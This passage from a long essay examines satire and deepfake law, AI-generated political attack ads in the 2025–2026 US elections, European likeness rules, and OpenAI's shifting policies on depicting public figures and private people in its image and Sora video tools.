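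Exempting satire may not solve the problem either. A conservative group in Montana sent mailers with altered images of candidates holding pride flags. PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026) reported that state officials dismissed three complaints because they considered the mailers satire. The group sued anyway to protect its future mailers. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the group. She objected mainly that the law treated damaging fakes more harshly than flattering ones. She also pointed to the law's exceptions for satire and parody, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026).

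The National Law Review article had recommended Arizona's law as a model two months earlier, partly because it exempts satire. The Montana ruling makes that advice less safe to follow. The mailers also show how broadly "satire" can be interpreted, since a picture of a candidate holding a flag has no obvious joke and could work much like an attack ad.

### Hustler v. Falwell

When Mendez defended political satire in his first order, he quoted *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court's main decision on parodies of public figures.

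In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a fake ad for the liqueur Campari. In the company's real ads, celebrities talked about their "first time," meaning their first time drinking Campari. In *Hustler*'s version, Jerry Falwell, a famous minister who had founded the conservative political group Moral Majority, described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom told readers not to take the ad seriously.

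Falwell sued for libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing real events. But it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, because that claim covers outrageous conduct that causes severe suffering, whether or not anyone believes what was said.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that public figures and officials cannot recover damages for emotional distress over a publication like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell could not meet that test because the jury had found that the ad made no believable factual claim.

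Rehnquist rejected two tests for separating unacceptable parodies from acceptable ones. The first was whether the parodist intended to hurt, which political cartoonists often do. The second was "outrageousness," which would let jurors punish jokes because they disliked the humor or the politics. He conceded that *Hustler*'s ad was inferior to the great political cartoons, but he doubted that any principled rule could protect them without also protecting the ad.

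### Why the tradition favors mocking the powerful

The Court's examples included a cartoon of George Washington as an ass and Thomas Nast's attacks on William "Boss" Tweed, who ran a corrupt political machine in New York. Such people have far more power than their critics. Ridicule lets critics with few resources challenge them, and people can enjoy it without following the details of a corruption scandal.

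Powerful people are also well placed to suppress jokes they dislike. Newsom called for a ban on videos like Kohls's two days after Kohls mocked the candidate of Newsom's party, and the Babylon Bee later made a parody of Newsom himself. Newsom may have been sincerely worried about voters, but a law that lets officials decide which political jokes go too far gives that decision to the people the jokes are about.

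This reasoning is about power, but the rule in *Hustler* covers all public figures, film actors as well as vice presidents. There are still reasons to allow parody of actors, who influence culture and present a carefully managed image to the public. But the argument that citizens need to ridicule those who rule them is much weaker for an actor, who governs nobody, than it is for Harris or a little-known rural judge.

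Prominence also matters because the audience has to know the target to get the joke. Most Americans know enough about Harris to doubt that she would call herself a diversity hire. They could not tell whether an odd confession in the voice of a school caretaker they had never heard of was exaggerated. His friends could, so a fake speech may work at his birthday party but not on the internet.

### Mocking a private individual

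*Hustler* does not give the same protection to someone who mocks a private individual. The target would still have no libel claim over a parody nobody could believe, but might recover for emotional distress if the conduct was outrageous enough. Many ordinary insults would not meet that standard.

The subject of the speech matters too. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected church members who picketed near a marine's funeral with signs attacking the military and homosexuality. The marine's father could not recover for emotional distress, because the signs mainly addressed matters of public concern. The Court noted that the church had no earlier conflict with the father that might suggest it was using a public issue to disguise a private attack.

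A user who asks a chatbot for a humiliating "apology" from a former partner usually has a private conflict with that person. Calling the result a parody does not connect it to any public issue, so the chatbot has much less reason to accept parody as a justification for this than for mocking the president.

Some cases in between are harder. Someone briefly known for shouting at a waiter in a viral video may be a fair subject for a joke about how people treat waiters, but that does not obviously justify having an AI invent confessions about the person's marriage.

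### Satire in newer European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires people and organizations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. For an "evidently" satirical or creative work, it requires only a disclosure that does not hamper the work's display or enjoyment. A short caption or a line in the credits might be enough, whereas AB 2839 required a notice that might cover the screen.

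The word "evidently" limits this concession. If viewers can't tell that a work is satire, its maker has to disclose the deepfake as clearly as anyone else would. The rule applies however famous the imitated person is, and it doesn't require their consent. It also doesn't bind someone who uses AI for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes, so it may not cover a user who makes a video of a former partner to amuse friends.

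Article 50 separately requires AI providers to mark what their systems generate so that software can detect it. A hidden mark would not interrupt a joke. But Masnick, Beadon and colleagues point out in *Deepfakes stories* that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI at all. A viewer could learn from it that Harris's voice was synthetic, but not whether Kohls was joking.

Denmark's 2026 bill would prohibit sharing realistic deepfakes of someone's face or voice without that person's consent. According to Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*, the bill exempts caricature, parody, satire and "criticism of power and society." The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, or that creates a specific danger to life or property.

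Danish satirists would therefore not need permission from the politicians they mock. As described, the exception does not seem to require a powerful target, so it could cover a parody of a baker as well as one of a prime minister. To stop a parody, the baker would have to rely on the limit for serious danger or on other laws. Politicians would be most tempted to stretch that same limit, because a candidate could argue that losing an election harms an essential interest.

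Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, has tried another way to control her voice, applying to register it as a European Union trademark with a four-second recording of herself saying "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" ("I am Giorgia Meloni"). People have circulated deepfakes of her, including some that show her in underwear, so she has good reason to want protection. That reason doesn't extend to jokes about her policies, and Biometric Update has warned that a leader could use such a trademark to block legitimate satire.

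Italian media reported that registration would not automatically stop AI imitations. Trademark law mainly governs signs used in trade, so it would be hard to use against a free satirical video. But the trademark could have an effect even without a court victory, because a platform that received a complaint from Meloni, a prime minister, might remove a video rather than pay lawyers to defend it.

### Does a realistic voice change anything?

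A cartoon is visibly a drawing, so nobody who saw Washington drawn as an ass thought he had posed for it. A cloned voice simulates the person rather than depicting them, so the voice itself doesn't reveal the imitation. Listeners have to recognize the joke from the words, the pictures or the setting.

Viewers can often recognize a parody from its content. In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, supporters of the candidate Spencer Pratt made AI videos of him as Batman, facing a version of Mayor Karen Bass based on the Joker. Viewers know this scene is fictional, however lifelike the faces are. The podcast The World and Everything in It (2025) played a line from The Babylon Bee's parody of Newsom, in which he promises a message in his "authentically recorded non AI voice." Real governors do not usually introduce themselves that way, so the line helps listeners recognize the parody.

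Kohls's video has similar signals, since candidates do not normally insult themselves in their own ads. But these signals depend partly on what the viewer already believes. Someone who thought Harris was chosen for her race and sex might hear the "diversity hire" line as an accidental admission.

Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The plaintiffs had reason to stress such mistakes, because AB 2839 applied only to content that seemed authentic. In the appeal over AB 2655, they argue that California never proved the content it targets had deceived a single voter. Both claims can be true if people believed a clip but didn't vote differently because of it, but together they make it hard to know how much deception to expect.

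The Harris video differs most from *Hustler* in whether people could believe it. Falwell lost because nobody could reasonably believe the ad, while AB 2839 covered only content that a reasonable person could mistake for an authentic record. *Hustler* alone therefore does not explain why the parodies covered by California's law deserve protection. Mendez had to rely on the law's other faults, including that it was vague and favored flattering fakes.

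Courts do not require a parody to be obvious to everyone. In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), the Supreme Court of Texas considered a satirical article about a local judge and a district attorney involved in jailing a 13-year-old over a violent school essay. The article claimed they had now pursued a six-year-old over a book report, and made up quotations for them. Some readers believed it. The court ruled for the newspaper because a reasonable reader, taking the article as a whole, would have recognized the satire.

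That standard is harder to apply when people see only part of a work. This problem predates AI. Many people think Sarah Palin said "I can see Russia from my house," but the comedian Tina Fey said it while playing her on television in 2008. Viewers of the original sketch could at least see that Fey was not Palin. A few seconds of cloned audio lack even that clue, and the Babylon Bee's line about a "non AI voice" could sound like a guarantee if someone cut out the rest.

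Neither Kohls nor the company whose software made the voice can control every repost, and it was Musk who brought the video to a vast new audience without its label. Still, an AI helping to write a parody can reduce the risk by making each line absurd enough to be recognized as a joke out of context. A ten-second clip of the president apologizing for losing Nebraska in a card game is still a joke. But if he apologizes for hiding a medical diagnosis, in a perfect copy of his voice, the clip becomes a fake confession, even if the full video has an absurd ending.

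## A candidate in an attack ad: real and invented words in synthetic video

Christopher Kohls could defend his video of Kamala Harris as a joke. Campaigns make most attack ads to persuade voters rather than amuse them, and in 2025 Republican groups began using realistic deepfakes of their opponents in these ads. The groups' main defense was that the opponents had really said the words.

### Chuck Schumer's real words

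On October 17, 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. It showed a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate minority leader, grinning and repeating, "Every day gets better for us." A narrator then said that the shutdown was making things worse across America and that "Democrats love it."

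Schumer had said those words to Punchbowl News, a politics site. According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), he then said that Democrats had expected health care to become the central issue and prepared for it, while Republicans had expected Democrats to give in within a day or two. Punchbowl published the quote only as text, so the NRSC had no footage of him saying it.

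Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told NPR that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown." But the interview's text does not show how Schumer sounded. Whoever made the video added the grin and the repetition that make him look proud. A reader might have thought he was gloating or talking drily about tactics.

A small, transparent "AI GENERATED" mark appeared in the bottom right corner of the video. YouTube added its own label for altered or synthetic content. X neither removed the post nor added a warning, according to Particle.news' *NRSC Posts AI-Generated Schumer Video During Shutdown Standoff*. Schumer's office did not respond to NPR's request for comment. A denial would have been awkward because complaining about the performance would have meant confirming the quote.

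### James Talarico's words, real and invented

The NRSC went further in March 2026 with an 85-second video of James Talarico, a state representative and the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas. Dale (2026), in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, reported that the synthetic Talarico read from the real Talarico's old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. Between tweets, it praised them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching." Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made these remarks. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad used "Talarico's real words" but had no comment on the added ones.

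In early September Talarico's Republican opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, posted another deepfake on X. It shows Talarico using crayons to write "let there be six genders" in a Bible and calling himself "a Christian who hates Christianity," according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*.

The ad's scene was invented, but its script drew on comments Talarico had made about God, gender and Christianity, some of them taken out of context. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, called the speech a "fabricated monologue," which is only partly right. In CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*, Talarico accused Paxton of putting "words in my mouth." When the interviewer asked whether he had made the statements in the ad, he answered, "Not all of those statements."

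That answer was accurate, but it sounds evasive. If Paxton had invented the whole speech, Talarico could have denied all of it. Because the ad mixed real remarks with invented ones, he would have had to go through it line by line, and few voters would have listened for that long.

News accounts of Paxton's video describe slogans and a donation code, but no AI label. X seems to have left the video up, since Rogelberg linked to the post on October 21. Texas has had a criminal law against deceptive political deepfakes since 2019, but Dale noted that it covers only the last 30 days before an election. Paxton posted his video about two months before the election.

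Talarico had many opportunities to reply. He gave television interviews, posted a video of his own, and ended his ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.," according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). He won in November. His replies fit Justice Powell's view in *Gertz* that people in public life can answer a falsehood, but answering took time. On the day of the CBS interview, he was also at a grocery drive, trying to talk about the cost of food.

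### How much campaigns spent, and how much they labeled

Deck's short Nieman Lab item, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), credited the $187 million figure to the journalism institute Poynter. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) credited it to the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Deck wrote that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, whereas NHPR reported that they accounted for "more than 90 percent" of the spending. NHPR's version better fits Wesleyan's October count, in which Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money.

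The finding that most AI ads did not disclose their use of AI also comes from that October count. Through October 11, Wesleyan had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, at a cost of $137 million. Only 27% carried a disclaimer, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. For the whole 2024 campaign, Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

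The Wesleyan Media Project described its method in an earlier release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with AI disclaimers, and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking. Their spending estimates came from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. They call their totals an undercount because nobody can always tell that an ad used AI. The method also makes labeled ads easier to find than unlabeled ones, so the true share of AI ads without a label is probably higher than 73%.

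But these totals don't show how much campaigns spent on deepfakes of their opponents. They include ads in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, where a missing label matters much less. They also don't count the people who see a video without the campaign paying to show it to them. Paxton himself spent almost nothing on ads between September 8 and 27, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), so his Bible video probably reached many of its viewers through social media and news coverage.

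Democrats made such videos too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted one of Donald Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs. Federal law does not regulate AI imitations in political ads. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had passed some kind of law by June 2026, most commonly a disclaimer rule. A federal judge had already ruled against California's law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

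### Do viewers discount what they know is fake?

A label can fail because viewers don't notice it. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told Dale that he missed the label on the NRSC's Talarico video when he first watched it. For most of the video, the label was faint and even smaller than at the start.

A label can also fail when people read and believe it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, then answered questions about the person's guilt. Some read a warning beforehand that the video was fake. Most of those who were explicitly warned still relied on the confession, including people who said they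 believed the warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out other explanations for the effect. The person confessing was also a stranger, so participants had little else to judge them by. Voters already have opinions about Schumer, so a fake may change their minds less. A first-time candidate for statewide office is closer to the stranger in the experiment, since many voters may see the deepfake before they see the candidate. If so, a label protects well-known politicians better than obscure ones.

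Fake video may not be much more persuasive than older kinds of fakery. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), presented more than 5,000 Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren in different formats. More than four in ten of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but the text and audio versions were about as convincing. The researchers made their videos around 2020, and a current one might be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that much of the damage comes from the false claim itself, which a law aimed only at video would not address.

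Neither experiment tested a video like the NRSC's of Schumer, in which the words were accurate and only the delivery was made up. Little evidence exists for that case beyond expert opinion. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know the video is synthetic (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

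Strategists told NHPR that AI ads had not swayed voters in any memorable way, and many of the candidates the ads supported lost. Those losses don't settle whether the ads worked, because candidates lose for many reasons and one party paid for nearly all of these ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that they may even backfire, because Americans distrust AI.

In a survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Greenwood also reported that 84% objected to a campaign generating a voice like its own candidate's. That candidate would presumably have agreed to it, so these voters seem to be objecting on their own behalf as well as the imitated person's.

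### Newsworthiness and public concern

Newsworthiness, the public's legitimate interest in a person or event, can justify using someone's identity without consent. Without some principle like this, Schumer could stop newspapers from printing his photograph beside a story about the shutdown. Newsworthiness also covers private individuals involved in a news event, though usually only in connection with that event.

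American courts use a related idea to decide how strongly the Constitution protects speech. Under *Snyder v. Phelps*, a case about funeral picketing, speech is on a matter of public concern if it relates to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community" or to a subject of legitimate news interest. Judges consider its content, form and context, and being offensive doesn't disqualify it. The test can't distinguish between the two videos because it depends mainly on subject matter, and a government shutdown and a Senate candidate's views on religion both easily qualify.

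An older New York case is more helpful on invented words. Warren Spahn, a star baseball pitcher, sued over an unauthorized children's biography whose author had made up dialogue and events. New York's highest court ruled for him in 1967, even though the book flattered him and he was newsworthy. It reasoned that his fame allowed others to report on his life but not to knowingly sell fiction as biography. The ruling rested on a state privacy law about commercial use, and an American court would give a political ad more protection than that book. But the court's distinction between reporting on a famous person and inventing dialogue for him fits these videos well.

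### The European criteria

The European Court of Human Rights uses a more detailed test, which it set out in two judgments on February 7, 2012. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both private life and free expression, and the judges had to balance the two.

In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband objected to magazine photographs of them on holiday. German courts had allowed one of the photographs, which accompanied an article about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that decision. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany*, the tabloid *Bild* had reported the arrest of a well-known television actor at Munich's Oktoberfest for possessing cocaine. German courts had restricted the coverage, and the European court held that this violated the publisher's freedom of expression.

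Taken together, the judgments ask:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and what the publication is about;
- how the person behaved beforehand, including toward the media;
- what the publication contains, what form it takes and what consequences it has;
- how the publisher obtained the information or pictures, and whether the information is true;
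- how severe the penalty for the publisher is.

These criteria do not bind American courts, and the judges developed them for real photographs and events. They still help show where the two videos differ.

Both videos contribute to a political debate. Prominence does little to distinguish them, since Schumer and Talarico are both politicians and both videos concern their politics. Schumer is much better known nationally, so a test based on fame alone would protect him less than Talarico, regardless of which video was more honest. The European judges consider a person's role as well as their fame, and allow more reporting on a politician's public functions than on the private life of someone with no public role.

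Both men's earlier conduct somewhat weakens their claim not to be imitated. Schumer gave his quote to a reporter, and Talarico had spoken publicly about religion and gender. Speaking publicly invites people to repeat and criticize what was said, but it does not mean agreeing to appear in an opponent's script.

The Schumer video is arguably the more misleading of the two in form. A senator talking and smiling looks like ordinary news footage, while a candidate scrawling in a Bible with crayons should make viewers suspicious.

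The videos differ most in how much of their content is true. Schumer said the sentence, so the NRSC can defend the words but not the grin. Paxton could defend only some of the words and none of the scene. The criterion about penalties also applies. Requiring the NRSC to use a larger label would be a mild response to the Schumer video and fairly easy to justify. The Texas law allows up to a year in jail, which would need a much stronger justification, even for Paxton's video.

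### Reporting, quoting and manufacturing a performance

A reporter can describe or quote what Schumer said about the shutdown, and the audience can compare the account with the interview. A deepfake creates an event that never took place, in which Schumer stands in front of a camera and enjoys himself. Its maker has to decide everything the written quote leaves open, and a political opponent will rarely make those choices in his favor.

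Political groups have also used the "real words" defense more loosely over time. For Schumer, it covered a sentence he had actually said. The NRSC then used it for a Talarico video that contained invented remarks. By October 2026, a group called Front Line Action was claiming only that its ad was "grounded" in the public statements of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. IBTimes UK reported that the ad showed him laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11," alongside a fabricated family photo of four veiled women. The ad carried an AI disclaimer. But the public's interest in El-Sayed's politics is a poor reason to invent pictures of his family, who were not candidates.

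The case for a manufactured performance is strongest when a politician's words matter and no usable recording exists. Britain had a version of this problem from 1988 to 1994, when the government barred broadcasters from airing the voices of representatives of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party linked to the IRA. Broadcasters hired actors to speak the words instead. The public arguably needed to hear what Sinn Féin's leaders were saying, but an actor's voice was enough, and viewers knew why they were hearing one.

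The Schumer deepfake gives viewers the false impression that they watched him say the quoted words. Campaigns might answer that few people will watch a quotation on a screen. AI also makes elaborate ads cheaper, which could help candidates with little money. One ad maker quoted by IBTimes UK said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. But an ad with a narrator reading Schumer's quote over his photograph would also be cheap, and it wouldn't create that false impression.

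So informing voters about a politician's conduct does not seem to require a realistic fake performance. But ridicule sometimes does require a likeness, so the reasoning in *Hustler v. Falwell* still matters. A Republican ad in Michigan put El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians in bronze armor inside a Trojan horse, plotting to take over the state. Viewers don't need a label to know that this never happened. Paxton could make a similar argument about the crayons in his video. But some of the video's lines were close to things Talarico had said, and viewers had no way to tell which lines were jokes.

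As a simple alternative, Farid suggested showing a picture of Schumer with the quote written over it. If a campaign asks an AI to "visualize" a politician's words, the AI could do the same and add the date, the source and the sentence that came next.

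## Celebrities: OpenAI's changing rules for images and video

A fake Chuck Schumer is objectionable partly because it can influence voters. Fakes of film actors rarely do that, and actors usually object instead to losing control of the face or voice they earn a living from when a stranger uses it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its response to that complaint several times. Its rules mostly refer to "public figures," which puts actors and senators in the same category.

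### From a block to an opt-out list

OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, had safeguards meant to block all pictures of public figures, including those for history lessons or political cartoons.

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, built on its GPT-4o model, that could draw many public figures from a written request. OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would no longer block images of adult public figures. It would apply the same limits as for uploaded photographs of people, including bans on erotic and hateful images, and would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

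OpenAI was stricter about artists' styles than about their faces. The generator refused any request for a picture in the style of a living artist, without the artist having to ask, but a famous painter who wanted protection for their own face had to request it.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* also set a stricter rule for photographs. It barred users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but for pictures made from text it offered public figures a form to opt out. On paper, a private individual in an uploaded photo was therefore better protected than a film star named in a text request.

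### Who is "important enough"?

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the list that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone, whatever their "status." OpenAI did not want to judge who is "important enough," so it let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves.

Jang had a point, because a company that blocks public figures has to decide whether a regional newsreader or a chess champion counts as one, and it will often get this wrong. She also argued that people who design safeguards tend to overlook the harmless and useful things those safeguards stop people from making.

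But the opt-out list did not help everyone equally. A model can draw people from their names mostly when their pictures appear often in its training data, so that data determined for whom the list was useful. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Someone the model could not draw from a name had little to opt out of, although a user could still upload that person's photograph.

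An opt-out also puts the burden on the person depicted. An actor has to learn that the generator exists, find and fill in the opt-out form, and do the same at every company with a similar product. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the software developer Willison (2025) wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. Many probably never knew they could, since OpenAI described the option in a technical document and a policy page that few actors are likely to read.

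Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, made a related objection in October 2025, when OpenAI's video generator was producing studios' characters. He said rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Actors can avoid having to search for fakes by opting out in advance, but some may not learn of the opt-out list until they find a fake.

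The opt-out creates a different problem when powerful people use it. OpenAI dropped the DALL·E block partly to allow satire and political speech, yet a president who filled in the form could stop ChatGPT from drawing him in a cartoon. An actor's refusal harms public debate much less. OpenAI could have denied the opt-out to people in high office without judging anyone's importance, because who holds an office is public record.

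### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI went back to a stricter rule for video. On September 30, 2025, it released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with an invitation-only social app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company would not let users generate videos of public figures from text. It would also block videos of any other real person who had not agreed through "cameo," a feature that let users put their own likeness into the app and control who used it. OpenAI also restricted uploads of images that showed a realistic person.

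A film star and a private individual therefore had the same opt-in protection. Fictional characters had less protection because their owners had to opt out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

The safeguards soon failed for Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Users generated his voice and likeness without his consent during the invitation-only launch, and he alerted SAG-AFTRA.

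On October 20, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agency groups. In his part, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston said he had been concerned for "all performers whose work and identity can be misused in this way." In the text SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said that opt-in had been its policy from the start. The company strengthened its safeguards but did not change the policy, so it conceded only that enforcement had failed.

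OpenAI's published tests gave little warning of this failure. The system card reports that the safeguards caught 98.4% of unsafe outputs in a test of sexual content using a real person's likeness. It doesn't report how often they stopped ordinary, nonsexual videos of people who had not consented, the kind made of Cranston.

His fame made him a likely target, but it also got him a remedy. Strangers were making videos of him that other people recognized, and his union and agency could take up his complaint. If the same safeguards had failed to protect the likeness of someone who wasn't famous, that person might never have heard about it.

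### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

In practice, Sora's opt-in rule did not cover the dead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users re-created the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the comedian Robin Williams.

The most notorious videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police, and that others used racial stereotypes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) described one in which he swore during his most famous speech. His daughter Bernice King objected that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Fortune (2025).

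OpenAI blocked videos of King on October 16, a little over two weeks after the launch. It acted only after his estate asked, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. In a statement quoted by CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used." Estates and authorized representatives could now ask OpenAI not to use a person's likeness.

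This was a bigger concession than the one to Cranston, because it changed who could object. But it was still an opt-out, and if families should control a dead person's likeness, it is odd to let strangers use it until the family complains. King's estate is a well-organized company that could negotiate a joint statement with OpenAI, but the grandchildren of a minor jazz singer may not know that anyone has put her in a video.

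There are decent reasons to be less strict about the dead. They cannot lose work or be embarrassed, and writers and filmmakers have always dramatized them without permission. A family with a veto could also block a fair but unflattering portrayal of a historical figure. These reasons support a documentary about King's disagreements with other civil rights leaders much more strongly than a clip of him shoplifting, which tells viewers nothing about him and demeans living people by repeating a stereotype.

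### Why film stars got more protection than friends

OpenAI published *Creating with Sora safely* on March 23, 2026. It still tried to block videos of public figures unless they had joined its consent feature, now called "characters." But users could make videos from photographs of friends and family after attesting that the people in them had agreed.

OpenAI therefore enforced the consent requirement itself for the film star but took the user's word that the friend had consented. This gave the public figure more protection than the private person, the reverse of American defamation law. ElevenLabs did the same when it blocked cloned voices of leading candidates and nobody else.

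The reversal occurs because software can identify famous people more easily than private ones. Someone who wants a video of a famous actor will probably type the actor's name, which a filter can recognize. If the user uploads a photograph instead, a system can in principle compare the face with known pictures of the actor. But if a user uploads a photograph of a former partner, the system would normally have no pictures to compare it with. To identify that person, the company would need a collection of ordinary people's faces, which raises the same privacy problem as a collection of their voices. Even if the company identified the person correctly, it would not know whether they had agreed to the video.

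A filter can estimate age from a face in a photograph, but it cannot detect whether the person gave permission. OpenAI's March 2025 image generator had a filter that sorted uploaded pictures into those with a realistic child, those with a realistic adult and those with neither. In a test on close to 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the realistic children, although about a fifth of the images it labeled that way were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

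Asking users to confirm that the person depicted has consented makes honest people stop and think, and it gives the company a reason to ban someone who lied. It is a weak defense against a vengeful former partner, who can lie about having consent.

So protection can depend on how easily a system can tell who someone is. Prominent people are usually easier to identify, but not always. A filter may fail to identify a county judge who is well known in her courthouse but rarely pictured online. It might also reject a private individual's own photograph because he looks like a film star.

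OpenAI protected people in uploaded photos by applying stricter content limits to them than to characters and watermarking any videos of them that users shared. Those measures help against humiliation and deception, but they do not give the person a say in how their likeness is used. Someone who set up a character could see every video that used it, including other people's drafts, and could delete the videos or withdraw permission. OpenAI described nothing similar for a friend in an uploaded photo, who might never know the video existed.

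The technology allowed a different arrangement. At launch, Sora restricted pictures of realistic people and relied on people to enroll themselves. This approach protects strangers without identifying them, because the system only has to detect that a photo contains a person. But it also blocks harmless uses, such as animating a picture of a late grandmother, who cannot enroll. In March 2026, OpenAI decided to accommodate those uses and accept weaker protection for people whose consent it could not check.

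### The end of Sora and the current rule

OpenAI announced the next day that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) added that OpenAI was also dropping plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney.

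The Sora app and website closed on April 26, so the March rules governed them for less than five weeks. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the service that let other developers use the model. OpenAI also promised to delete users' data eventually, but it cannot delete copies that people downloaded and posted elsewhere.

ChatGPT still makes images. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated April 21, warned that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, "including political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people." OpenAI said such images break its usage policies and that it uses several layers of filters to stop them. It repeated this on September 8 in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), its latest statement of the rule for a new image model.

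The current rule does not distinguish between famous and unknown people, and it is vaguer than the one from March 2025. OpenAI may mean to forbid all realistic fakes of real people or only sensitive ones, so it is unclear whether a flattering picture of an actor buying coffee is allowed. Neither system card mentions the opt-out list, so an actor who opted out in 2025 cannot tell from them whether OpenAI still honors that choice.

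It is also hard to tell how well the rule works, because OpenAI gave no separate figure for real people. The company tested Images 2.5 with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures, and about 1.1% of the requests got a forbidden picture past the filters. The figure for Images 2.0 was 1.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI counted "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters, and about 1.6% of the requests in that category got through.

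Most users do not write requests like these, so the real failure rate is probably much lower. But by September people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), so even a tiny failure rate could produce a lot of fakes.

OpenAI last revised its policies on November 20. It tells users in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements." For a celebrity, the most useful of those requirements is often the right of publicity.

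### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it comes from state law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, traces it to the case of Abigail Roberson, who was not famous. A flour company had printed her portrait on 25,000 posters without her consent, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her. After a public outcry, the state passed a privacy law in 1903, which the baseball player Warren Spahn later used against his biographer.

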